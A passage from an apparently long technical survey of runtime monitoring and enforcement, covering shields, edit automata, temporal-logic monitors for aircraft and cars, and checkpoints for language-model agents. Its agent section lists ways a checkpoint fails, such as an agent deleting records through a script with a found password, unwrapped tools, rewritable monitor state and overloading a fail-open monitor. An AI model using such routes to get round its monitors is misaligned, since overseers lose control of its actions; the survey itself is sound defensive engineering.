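This rule has the same form as the response rule, so an LTL3 monitor never reaches a verdict on it. An edit automaton can still enforce it. The automaton holds back each deletion but returns a success message to the agent. When the agent issues a receipt, the automaton releases the deletions and the receipt in their original order. If no receipt ever comes, the deletions never take effect. Ligatti and colleagues point out that database transactions work in much the same way.

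They prove that the method works for *renewal properties*, for which an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite initial parts do. (The empty run must also comply, and a program must be able to judge any finite run.) Every safety property is a renewal property. The receipt rule stops being one if each record needs its own receipt. Consider a run that begins

delete(A), delete(B), receipt(A), delete(C), receipt(B), delete(D), receipt(C)

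and continues in this pattern forever. Every deletion gets its receipt, but one receipt is always outstanding, so the automaton never reaches a point at which it can release what it holds. Ligatti and colleagues give the same argument for programs that open and close files or other resources.

A monitor can report an action as done while holding it back only if the program doesn't need the result yet. It can't do this with an email, for example, if the program needs the reply to continue. Some actions also have a different effect if delayed, and the monitor may be unable to insert others because it lacks a secret key they require. These exceptions probably cover a large share of a language-model agent's interesting tool calls.

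### When blocking the last step is too late

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and the outflow is between zero and one litre a second. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

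Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the controller wants to open the valve. In the worst case, water enters at the full rate and none leaves:

| Time | Level | If the valve is open for the next second | If it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 95 | the level reaches 97 | complies |
| 1 s | 97 | the level reaches 99 | breaks the three-second rule |
| 2 s | 99 | the level reaches 101, an **overflow** | breaks the three-second rule |

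A checkpoint that checks only one step ahead permits the first two choices, since neither breaks a rule. At two seconds, every available choice breaks a rule, so it can't permit any of them. The controller could have avoided the violation only by leaving the valve closed at the start, when the tank was still five litres below its capacity.

We can find the safe limit by working backwards. With one compulsory second of inflow left, any level of 98 litres or more could reach 100. That threshold drops to 96 with two seconds left and to 94 with three, as when the controller is about to open the valve. In whole litres, the valve may therefore open only at 93 or below. Closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank before it may open again, so it has to stay open until the level reaches 4.

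A program can do this calculation for any safety rule and any finite model of the surroundings by solving a *safety game*. In this game, the environment chooses what happens next within the limits of the model, and the system chooses the actions. The program starts with the set of all states that break no rule. It then removes each state from which the environment can force the play out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states are the *winning region*. From any of them, the system has an action that keeps it inside the region, whatever the environment does.

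A *shield* is a component that permits only such actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it never blocks more than is necessary under the model. The tank's game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The deletion rule doesn't require this calculation, because the agent can always comply by not deleting. A simple checkpoint is enough whenever the system can leave out the forbidden action.

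A shield can sit in front of the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit behind the agent and replace any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. The second arrangement works even with an existing agent that wasn't designed to use a shield.

Both depend on the model. If the inflow reaches three litres a second, a tank that was at 93 litres when the valve opened can overflow. The published construction also counts any observed departure from the model as a win for the system, so the shield permits every action from then on. That makes sense in a proof that assumes the environment matches the model, but in a real plant it removes the protection just when something unexpected has happened. An engineer would do better to raise an alarm at that point, as Tian's out-of-model verdict does.

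### Shields for learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues built their shields for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Without a shield, the agent usually must make a dangerous mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In their simulated driving task, the unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. On the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when the submarine must or must not surface, without changing the agent's performance.

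The results of the grid-world experiments were more mixed. When the shield replaced an action, the researchers could either punish the agent for its original choice or give it the reward for the replacement. In the larger grid, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three preferred actions and was not punished. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent that received large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward.

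No shield in these experiments took more than about two seconds to compute, but the tasks were small simulations, and for the grid worlds the shield had an exact model of the environment. The researchers consider the need for a model the method's main drawback, and they think it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the environment.

More recent shields don't require certainty that an action is safe. If every action carries some small risk, a worst-case game leaves no safe action. TempestPy, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), therefore computes each action's risk from a probabilistic model, and the shield enforces a threshold set by the user. The model leaves out everything irrelevant to safety, which can make it far smaller. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the model. A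 guarantee from a learned model is only as reliable as the data used to learn it, and it's hard to see how anyone would obtain a useful model for an agent that can browse the web and run arbitrary commands.

### Four assumptions behind prevention

AgenticRV, Ferrando's monitoring framework for agents, checks one action at a time without a model of the environment. Small connectors called *adapters* generate events from the agent's use of local tools in LangGraph, its calls through MCP, and its messages to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol. Each monitor receives only the fields its rule needs, and a decision manager combines the verdicts and instructs the adapter to release or block the action. Other systems, such as AgentSpec, also block agents' actions, but AgenticRV lets each monitor use its own rule language.

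Ferrando proves that such a checkpoint prevents every violation under four assumptions. Let u be the sequence of effects that have taken place, x the effect the agent now wants, and L the set of permitted sequences. L must contain the empty sequence and every initial part of its members, as it does for a safety rule. The proof is by induction. At the start, u is empty, so it is in L. If the checkpoint blocks x, u stays the same and remains in L. If it releases x, then u followed by x is in L, because the checkpoint releases an effect only when the resulting sequence is permitted.

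| Assumption | A failure of the deletion rule without it |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through the checkpoint | The agent finds a database password and deletes the record with a script |
| Checks and effects happen one at a time | Someone revokes the approval after the check but before the deletion |
| The monitor rejects every forbidden effect | The formula requires only "once approve", so a revoked approval still counts |
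| A rejection or a monitor failure stops the action | The adapter only observes the call, so the deletion goes ahead despite the verdict |

The first assumption is hard to check because a system may offer many ways to do the same thing. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, where some of the ways to send a message may be hidden deep inside the system. In AgenticRV, calls to an unwrapped tool bypass the checkpoint, as does anything a remote agent does on its own machine. An agent that can rewrite the monitor's stored bit can also defeat the check, so Schneider requires that the program have no write access to that bit.

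Concurrency breaks the second assumption even if the log is in order. Suppose each approval permits one deletion and the agent requests two at once. If both checks run before either deletion, both pass. To prevent this, the check and the deletion must be one indivisible operation, such as a database transaction that reads the approval, marks it as used and removes the record.

The third assumption covers the formula, the monitor and the information the monitor receives, which has to meet Ferrando's sufficiency condition. He tested it with two monitors on a scripted agent that handles security incidents. Before the agent may repair a system, a temporal monitor requires an approval within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three. It also rejects reports that the application has classified as secret. The other monitor reads each report's text and destination. The agent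 made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests executed (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

One of the temporal monitor's two misses was a secret report that the application had wrongly classified as harmless, so no temporal formula could have caught it from that input. Ferrando wrote the cases to distinguish between the two monitors, so the pair's perfect score doesn't measure how well they would do on an unscripted agent. He also ran a small language model in the same setting, but only once in each of four scenarios.

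### Keeping attempts apart from effects

Once a checkpoint can block actions, the log contains two kinds of deletion: those the agent attempted and those that happened. In the example log, the checkpoint blocks the attempt at step 5, so the record survives. A monitor that checks the whole rule over all attempts still moves to "violated" at that step and stays there, as the three-state monitor for the future form does. If the checkpoint blocks whenever the verdict is "violated", it will then refuse every later deletion, including the one at step 7 that has a fresh approval:

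| Step | Attempt | Monitor with a permanent verdict | Monitor that checks the current request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | delete | released | released |
| 5 | delete | blocked | blocked |
| 7 | delete | **blocked** | released |

The permanent verdict correctly records that the agent attempted an unauthorised deletion, which an auditor will want to know. But it doesn't show whether the current deletion is allowed. To decide that, the checkpoint can use the condition inside the G, which the short past-time program evaluates again at each step. Ferrando recommends this kind of check for an agent that should be able to recover from a refusal. If one bad attempt is reason enough to abort the task, the checkpoint should use the permanent verdict instead.

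Resetting the monitor after each refusal is dangerous with some rules. Suppose a rule forbids deletion after a legal hold. The checkpoint refuses the first attempt to delete, but the reset erases the hold from the monitor's memory, so an identical second attempt succeeds. Tian's monitors avoid this because they keep their memory through a reset.

A monitor can also make the opposite error and count a blocked attempt as a completed action. If each approval permits one deletion and another monitor blocks the agent's first attempt, the approval should still be available for the second. A monitor that marks the approval as used on the first attempt will wrongly refuse the second.

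### When no verdict arrives

The checkpoint needs a default for when the monitor crashes, runs out of time or loses track of events. *Fail-open* systems release the action, and *fail-closed* systems block it. Only fail-closed behaviour meets Ferrando's fourth assumption. With a fail-open checkpoint, anyone who can overload the monitor can delete records.

Failing closed is clearly better for deletions, because a deletion can usually wait an hour and a deleted record may be impossible to recover. The choice is less obvious when refusing an action causes harm, as it would for an agent that shuts off an overheating machine. Revocations should never wait for a verdict, since they only take permission away. A team can set a separate default for each type of action.

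Under LTL3, the verdict on the deletion rule stays inconclusive as long as the agent complies, so a checkpoint that blocked on every inconclusive verdict would refuse all deletions, even approved ones. The checkpoint should instead block a deletion only if it would complete a bad prefix.

The agent has to wait while the monitor works. Eight of Ferrando's test monitors, which return verdicts immediately, together added only 0.87 milliseconds to a tool call. A monitor that relies on a remote service or a database query would take longer, so AgenticRV gives each monitor a deadline. A late verdict can't change the decision, but it can still trigger a repair, such as restoring the record from a backup.

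### Enforcing rules with data and deadlines

An enforcer for MFOTL can *suppress* some events, *cause* others, and only *observe* the rest. For the records agent, the enforcer can suppress deletions and cause automatic notices to a record's owner, but it can only observe a manager's revocations. An enforcer can enforce a rule of the form "whenever p happens, q must happen at the same step" only if it can suppress p or cause q.

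*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) applies this idea to data-protection law, where an enforcer can enforce some rules by preventing the use of personal data. The enforcer can likewise enforce the deletion rule with its 24-hour limit by suppressing deletions. The formula would also become true if the enforcer itself created an approval just before the deletion, so whoever configures the enforcer must keep approvals off the list of events it may cause.

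*Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) worked out which rules in a safety fragment of MFOTL an enforcer can keep by suppressing and causing events. That enforcer acted only in response to events, and its rules could not refer to the future. A rule with a deadline needs an enforcer that can act when nothing else is happening. Suppose the owner of a record must receive a notice within 30 minutes of its deletion:

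**G ∀r (delete(r) → F[0,30] notify(r))**

In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues developed an enforcer that can carry out such obligations itself. They extended it as EnfGuard in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*. When the agent deletes record 1 at minute 0, the enforcer stores the obligation to notify the record's owner within 30 minutes. It reduces the time remaining at each clock tick and drops the obligation if the agent sends the notice. If the agent has not sent it by minute 30, the enforcer does. If the agent did nothing more until minute 50, an enforcer that waited for the next event would act 20 minutes late.

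This gets around Schneider's difficulty with deadlines. The enforcer can't stop the clock, but it can produce the required event in time.

No program can determine for every MFOTL formula whether it is enforceable, so EnfGuard accepts only formulas that pass a set of syntactic checks. The checks exclude rules that would set off an endless chain of actions, such as a rule that every notice numbered n must be followed by another numbered n + 1. The researchers prove that EnfGuard is sound for all the formulas it accepts but transparent for only some of them, so for the others it may intervene unnecessarily.

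EnfGuard also supports sums, counts and user-defined statistics. One example rule requires an alert when a data centre has had an unusual number of unplanned server reboots in the past 30 minutes. On six sets of real and artificial rules and logs, EnfGuard kept up with as many as 1,000 to 10,000 events per second and was up to 30 times as fast as earlier work. An agent that makes a few tool calls per second is far below that rate.

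A correct formula does not guarantee that the enforcer can cause an event. If the mail server is down at minute 30, the owner gets no notice even if the enforcer commands one. EnfGuard also waits for the agent to act until the last permitted moment before it intervenes, so a message that takes two minutes to deliver will arrive late. A limit of 25 minutes in the formula would leave some time for delivery and a second attempt.

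## Monitoring aircraft, cars and robots

Monitors for physical systems read *signals*, which are measurements of quantities such as distance, speed or temperature over time. An event log can record whether an agent deleted a record, but an event such as "too close" doesn't show how large the gap between two cars is or how fast it is shrinking. Blocking a command also achieves less than it did for the records agent, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving whatever command the monitor blocks.

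### The margin of a requirement

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses comparisons such as "distance ≥ 10" as its basic statements, and its temporal operators take time intervals, as they do in MFOTL. If a car must keep at least 10 metres from the vehicle ahead for 3 seconds, the rule is

**G[0,3] (distance ≥ 10)**

A signal satisfies or violates this formula, but it also has a *robustness value*, the margin by which it meets the requirement (if positive) or misses it (if negative). Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, define the value step by step:

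| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| distance ≥ 10 | distance at t, minus 10 |
| ¬p | the robustness of p with its sign reversed |
| p ∧ q | the smaller of the two values |
| p ∨ q | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] p | the lowest value of p from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] p | the highest value of p from t + a to t + b |

Suppose the car measures its distance once a second and gets 14, 12, 11 and 9 metres.

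| Time | Distance | Margin of this sample | Lowest margin so far | Possible final margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14 m | 4 m | 4 m | −10 to 4 m |
| 1 s | 12 m | 2 m | 2 m | −10 to 2 m |
| 2 s | 11 m | 1 m | 1 m | −10 to 1 m |
| 3 s | 9 m | −1 m | −1 m | −1 m |

After the third sample, the margin so far is 1 metre. The three seconds are not over, so the final margin could still fall as low as −10, since a distance can't be negative, but it can't exceed 1. The fourth sample settles it at −1, which means the car missed the requirement by 1 metre. Deshmukh and colleagues call the range in the last column the *robust satisfaction interval*. The rule is certainly violated once the whole range is below zero and certainly satisfied once it is all above zero.

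*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes a standard monitor that reports only true, false or unknown. Such a monitor would return "unknown" three times and then "false". The shrinking margin gives a driver or controller some warning.

Margins are harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. Suppose the car must also stay below a speed limit, and has 2 metres of distance and 1 metre per second of speed to spare. The combined margin is the smaller number, 1, so speed determines it. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, its margin becomes 3.6, so distance determines the combined margin instead. Changing units never changes the sign of the margin, but an engineer who wants to compare margins has to decide how many metres are worth one metre per second.

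### Checking a moving window

During a drive, the car must keep its distance all the time, so the monitor needs the lowest distance over the latest 3 seconds at every new sample. It doesn't have to search the whole window each time. Once a new sample is as low as an earlier one, the earlier one can never again be the lowest, because it will also leave the window sooner. The monitor can delete it. If the next four distances are 13, 12, 15 and 14 metres, the monitor keeps these samples:

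| Time | New distance | Samples kept | Margin over the last 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 9 m | 9 | −1 m |
| 4 s | 13 m | 9, 13 | −1 m |
| 5 s | 12 m | 9, 12 | −1 m |
| 6 s | 15 m | 9, 12, 15 | −1 m |
| 7 s | 14 m | 12, 14 | 2 m |

Each sample enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per sample does not depend on the window's length. The table shows that one low reading keeps the margin negative for several samples, which an operator should count as one incident rather than four.

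In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) measured the computing resources that different kinds of verdict require. They ran their STL monitoring library, also called MSTLO, on a laptop with a signal sampled once a second. The response rule in the table requires that whenever the signal exceeds 0.5 during a 1,000-second period, it falls below 0 within 100 seconds. The "until" rule requires the signal to fall below 0 within 1,000 seconds and to stay below 0.5 until it does.

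| What the monitor reports | Response rule, time per sample | "Until" rule, time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| The margin, once it is final | 0.29 µs | 4.39 µs |
| True or false, at the end of the window | 0.29 µs | 3.73 µs |
| True or false, as soon as it is certain | 0.27 µs | 1.12 µs |
| The range of possible margins | 469 µs | 2,730 µs |

The range takes so long to compute because the monitor can rarely delete a sample when the ranges overlap. At 2,730 microseconds per sample, the monitor could not keep up with a sensor that reports 1,000 times a second. Early true-or-false verdicts seem better for most onboard monitors, and the range seems suited only to simple rules where advance warning justifies the computing time.

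An early verdict also saves time in simulation. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped simulations of industrial car models as soon as the verdict was certain. This cut simulation time by 10–20% in most of their experiments, and the monitor added less than 1%.

### What sampling and noise do to the verdict

A monitor receives the distance only when it samples. Deshmukh and colleagues assume that a signal keeps its last value until the next sample, so in the example the violation begins at 3 seconds. If the distance instead fell at a constant rate from 11 to 9 metres, the violation began at 2.5 seconds.

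The monitor can also miss a violation that occurs between samples. Suppose the gap changes by at most 4 metres per second and two samples, one second apart, both show 11 metres. The gap could have fallen to 9 metres halfway between them and recovered. To guarantee at least 10 metres at all times, the monitor has to require 12 metres at each sample. With ten samples a second, 10.2 metres is enough. In general, the extra allowance is half the maximum rate of change times the time between samples.

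If the measurement error has a known limit, the error in the margin has the same limit, because taking the lowest or highest of several values never increases the largest error. If every reading is within 0.5 metres of the truth, the −1 metre in the example means a true margin between −1.5 and −0.5 metres at the sampled moments, which is still a certain violation. If readings can be off by 1.5 metres, the true margin is between −2.5 and 0.5 metres, and the verdict should be inconclusive.

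Occasional wild readings are worse, because a single falsely low one can become the lowest value in a window. If one reading in 1,000 is falsely low, independently of the others, a one-minute window with ten samples a second contains at least one false low about 45% of the time. Averaging neighbouring readings helps, but it can hide real violations. The average of the last two distances in the example, 11 and 9, is 10, so the averaged signal complies.

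Radio links also introduce errors. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, note that dropped telemetry from unmanned aircraft can cause spurious readings, and that engineers then have to tune their monitors by hand. They developed a logic for working out which properties survive lost, repeated, reordered or corrupted messages. For the distance rule, repeating a reading with its original timestamp is harmless because it doesn't change the minimum, but losing the reading of 9 metres hides the violation.

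### Fitting a monitor on board

A flight computer has a fixed amount of memory, so its monitor must never need more than the engineers reserved. The monitor must deliver each verdict in time for a person or system to act on it, without slowing or disturbing the flight software. This last condition matters for certification as well as safety, because changing approved flight software can force the manufacturer to have it approved again.

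One solution is to put the monitor on separate hardware that only reads the signals. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes the first trials of stream monitoring on unmanned aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), in which the flight control and the monitor did not run on separate hardware. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues instead ran the monitor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

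*Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that could share a chip with the processor it observes. It handles up to 16 propositions, 16 operators and time limits of 256 steps, and takes up 0.55 square millimetres. In simulation it accepts 1.25 billion events a second, and users can load a new rule without changing the circuit. At that rate, 256 steps last only 0.2 microseconds, so a rule about 3 seconds of driving needs a much slower stream of samples.

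A circuit has only past inputs, so a hardware monitor can't directly check rules about the future. In *Applying High-Level Synthesis for Synthesizing Hardware Runtime STL Monitors of Mission-Critical Properties*, Selyunin, Nguyen and colleagues rewrite each rule to refer to past inputs and delay the verdict. In their example, a missile that receives a launch signal must receive a fire signal within 4 time units, and must not detonate for 5 units after that. The verdict on each launch signal comes 9 units after the signal.

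### R2U2 and mission-time logic

R2U2 (the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) monitors such systems and has software and FPGA versions. Its rules are written in *mission-time linear temporal logic* (MLTL), which is LTL with a finite interval, measured in whole time steps, on every temporal operator. The basic statements in MLTL are true or false, so R2U2 first turns a measurement into a statement such as "distance ≥ 10" and does not compute the margin by which it holds or fails.

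The intervals determine how much memory a rule needs. R2U2 evaluates a formula as a tree, and each part stores its results in a queue until the part above can use them. Take the rule that if the battery is low, the aircraft must start landing within 5 steps:

**¬low ∨ F[0,5] landing**

The value of "¬low" is available at once, but the value of "F[0,5] landing" may take 5 more steps. The queue for "¬low" must therefore hold 6 results, the current one and 5 that are waiting. The other queue needs only one place. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, give the general formula:

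**queue size = max(longest delay of any sibling − own shortest delay, 0) + 1**

Siblings are the parts that feed the same operator. R2U2 also merges equal results from consecutive steps into one entry, but engineers have to reserve space for the worst case.

Aurandt and colleagues rewrote R2U2 from C into Rust, a language whose safe subset prevents many memory errors, and made it run without an operating system. They also changed which operators R2U2 evaluates directly. An "or" used to take four instructions, because R2U2 expressed it through "and" and "not", and now takes one. "Until" can now give a result before both of its parts are known. On rules for a small satellite and a sounding rocket and on two sets of random rules, they compared the new version with the old:

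| Measure | Improvement over the C version |
|---|---|
| Latency that 95% of steps stayed within | 1.5 to 10.5 times lower |
| Memory for queues | 1.5 to 3 times smaller |
| Memory for instructions | 2 to 2.7 times smaller |

On a 48-megahertz microcontroller with 48 kilobytes of working memory, a step took 2.5 to 8 milliseconds on average, depending on the set of rules. The slowest set therefore allows about 125 steps a second. To guarantee a response time, an engineer needs a limit that no step exceeds, which averages and 95% figures do not provide.

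The researchers proved by hand that the algorithms for all the operators are correct. In doing so they found errors in the old version, including a queue of size one that always appeared empty. Earlier developers had unknowingly hidden this problem by making every queue two places longer than necessary. A program called Verus then checked that the Rust code of 25 operators matches its specification. Verus could not handle some of the code, such as decimal arithmetic, and nobody has proved correct the compiler that translates formulas for R2U2. The team relied on testing for both.

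The new version also changes the meaning of "since" when its interval doesn't start at zero. For "¬revoke since approve" with an interval from 1 to 24 hours, the usual definition forbids a revocation at any time after the approval. R2U2 now checks for revocations only within the interval, so it ignores any from the last hour. To use the deletion rule with a minimum approval age in R2U2, a team would have to add a separate condition that rules out revocations in that hour.

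### Copilot and RTLola

In Copilot, which NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, a monitor is a set of equations between streams of values. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, in which one stream holds the average of the last five temperatures. Whenever the average falls below 18 degrees, the monitor calls a function that turns on the heating.

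Copilot accepts only equations that use current and past values and need a limited history. It then generates C code that keeps each stored stream in a *ring buffer*, a fixed-length array where each new value overwrites the oldest. The thermostat's buffer holds five values. The generated code has no loops or recursion, so the work per step is limited too.

Scott and colleagues built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the generated C code calls the functions specified by the original equations, with the same values. It took just under a year to build and found several bugs in Copilot, including a sign function that returned 1 for zero instead of 0. The proof treats decimal operations as unknown functions and only checks that both versions apply the same ones in the same order. It also relies on the C compiler and applies to code compiled without optimisation.

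RTLola also uses equations between streams, but it can evaluate them at a fixed rate. In one example, every second, a monitor computes the average altitude over the last 60 seconds and warns the operator if it exceeds 300. Because the computation runs on a clock, it continues even when a sensor stops sending data.

RTLola analyses a specification's resource use before it generates the monitor, so engineers can reject a specification that needs too much. RTLola can bound memory use when values are computed at fixed rates. For example, to average the last 60 seconds of altitude once a second, a monitor needs to store only 60 sums and 60 counts, however many readings arrive. Proving the generated code correct takes far more memory than running it. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) reports using about 3 gigabytes to check the code generated from a specification in Lola,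 RTLola's predecessor, although this check happens before the flight and on a larger computer.

### What happened in deployments

Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, is the clearest case of a monitor solving an existing problem. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* that the robot could not tell knee-joint faults apart, such as a drifting sensor and a wrong assumption about its surroundings, so it froze in the middle of tasks in the station's confined space. The existing version of the R2U2 monitor was too large for the robot's hardware. After the team redesigned its main algorithms, it fitted into unused space on the chip that controls the knee and distinguished the faults in real time.

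At NASA's Langley Research Center, Scott and colleagues' Copilot monitors flew on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To justify the flights, the team supplied the proof that the C code matched the specification. Their evidence that time and memory stayed within limits was weaker than a proof because it came from randomised tests and measurement. In another NASA project, Dutle, Munoz and colleagues (2020, *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*) generated Copilot monitors from requirements in structured English. These monitors run inside the drone software during flight.

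The longest industrial account is Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, who worked for three years with Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. They tested RTLola monitors on stored logs, then in simulation, then on the aircraft's own hardware, and finally during a flight of a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms. The monitors covered several kinds of problem:

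- They identified the phase of flight and flagged moments when no phase fitted the data.
- They checked that the drone stayed inside its permitted area.
- They compared the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast with data from a second sensor, because an attacker can fake the broadcasts.
- They checked that a remote-control computer switched to its secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one.

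Not every monitor reached the flight test, where the monitor ran in the ground station and informed the remote pilot. The main lesson was that each test environment took extra work because it delivered its data differently, even though the specifications stayed stable. The team therefore built a separate layer to translate the data and left the monitor unchanged. They do not report how many faults the monitors found. The project is good evidence that a company can fit temporal monitors into aircraft development, but it provides little evidence of how much safer the aircraft became.

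### Traffic rules and recorded drives

Traffic law contains phrases such as "sufficient distance" that are too vague for a monitor to check. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic. They used the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions to make the wording precise, then checked the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

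In their distance rule, the required distance depends on both vehicles' speeds rather than being a fixed 10 metres, because the car behind must be able to stop if the one in front brakes hard. The rule must also take earlier events into account. If another vehicle cuts in, the driver behind is suddenly too close through no fault of their own, so the formula allows a short time to restore the gap. A monitor that checked only the current distance would wrongly report a violation by that driver.

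The recordings show ordinary traffic, so the study tested whether the formulas can be applied to real driving, not whether an automated car obeys them. Checking an automated car would also require confidence in its perception. If the car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, it records no distance to it, so its log satisfies the rule whatever the actual distance.

### Handing control to a simple controller

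When nobody could react to a warning in time, engineers can have the monitor switch control from a complex controller, such as a neural network, to a simple, verified one. This is called a Simplex architecture or *run-time assurance*. The complex controller can remain unverified as long as the switch always happens early enough. Swenson, Clark and colleagues (2016) applied this architecture to the system that turns a small satellite in *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control*.

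A monitor that switches to the backup controller only when the safety rule is broken usually switches too late. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and must stop at least 10 metres from it. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor switched when the distance fell below 10 metres, the car would hit the obstacle.

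Even 50 metres is too late, because the switch takes time. Say the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the complex controller passes one check and then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for the whole half second:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled before the brakes respond | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
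| Braking from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 5) | 44.1 m |
| Required gap at the end | | 10 m |
| **Total** | | **64.35 m** |

The complex controller may therefore keep control at this speed only while the measured distance is at least 64.35 metres plus any measurement error. Engineers work backwards from the danger, as they do for a shield. To justify the arrangement, they must show that whenever the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge, nothing that controller does before the switch takes effect can put the car in a state where the backup can't keep it safe. They must also show that the backup does keep the car safe after taking over, including in the middle of a turn.

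Engineers usually require some extra distance or a minimum time before returning control to the complex controller. If it regained control as soon as the distance reached 64.35 metres again, the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

All of this depends on the physical assumptions. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the total rises to 108.45 metres. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes ModelPlex, a framework whose monitors check the controller's decisions and whether the surroundings behave as the model assumes. These monitors would detect weaker braking, but possibly only once the car had started to brake. A cautious threshold avoids this problem but means using the backup more often, which is a real drawback if the complex controller is the reason for building the car.

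### Predicting a violation

A monitor can also estimate when a violation will happen. In Baumeister and colleagues' work with Volocopter, the monitor for the permitted flight area computes the drone's distance to each boundary line and approximates the time until the drone would cross one. A drone that is 60 metres from the boundary and approaching it at 12 metres per second has about 5 seconds left. The estimate assumes that the drone keeps its course and speed, and it does not include a probability.

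Scott and colleagues' Copilot monitor for avoiding other aircraft makes a similar assumption. If s is the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity, the time to their closest approach is

**t = −(s · v) / |v|²**

Suppose the other aircraft is 3,000 metres ahead and 400 metres to the side, and closes at 100 metres per second along the forward direction. Then t is 300,000 / 10,000 = 30 seconds, and the horizontal distance will then be 400 metres. With limits of 600 metres and 35 seconds, the monitor reports a horizontal violation now, although the aircraft are still 3 kilometres apart. The full rule also requires them to be close in height, or soon to be. The prediction is wrong if either aircraft turns.

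A monitor needs either an accurate probabilistic model of the system, like those the newer shields use, or past data to attach a probability to a prediction. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors and works with any predictor, including a neural network.

Suppose a monitor predicts a car's distance margin over the next 3 seconds. Engineers make one such prediction on each of 99 test drives and record how much it overestimated the margin. The 95th smallest of these errors is 1.8 metres. If the next drive is of the same kind as the test drives, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is at most 1.8 metres with at least 95% probability. A predicted margin of 2.5 metres then means a real margin of at least 0.7 metres, with the same probability.

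"Of the same kind" is a strong condition, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. It means that the order of the 100 drives must carry no information. The condition fails if the test drives took place in summer and the new one is in snow, or if the manufacturer has since retrained the controller. The 95% is also an average over drives, so the prediction could be right on nearly every clear day and wrong on most foggy ones. It covers only one prediction per drive. A monitor that makes a new prediction every second is more likely to be wrong at least once, unless the engineers calibrate it for the whole drive.

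The method needs many test runs when failures must be very rare. For an error probability of δ, it needs at least 1/δ − 1 runs to give a finite bound. That is 19 runs for 5% and 999 for 0.1%. Volocopter's target is at most one failure in a billion flight hours, and a bound with an error probability of one in a billion would require at least 999,999,999 test flights.

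## Monitoring language-model agents

An agent built on a language model affects the outside world only through its tool calls. Each call has a name, arguments and a place in the order of events, so a temporal monitor gets a discrete trace, without the sampling and noise that complicate a car's signals. The events also arrive slowly enough for almost any monitor described so far to keep up.

Runtime monitoring is harder when the system is a language-model agent. The model composes its calls freely, so nobody has a model of its behaviour accurate enough to compute a shield. One call may run a script that reads, copies and uploads hundreds of files, but appear in the trace as a single event. The significance of a call also often depends on text. "Send the report" is the same call whether the report contains a weather forecast or someone's medical history, and an approval may be only the words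 "fine, go ahead" in a chat message.

Designers have tried monitoring agents by observing finished tool calls, tool calls as the model writes them, summaries of the agent's situation, and the effects of commands on the computer.

### Rules on finished tool calls

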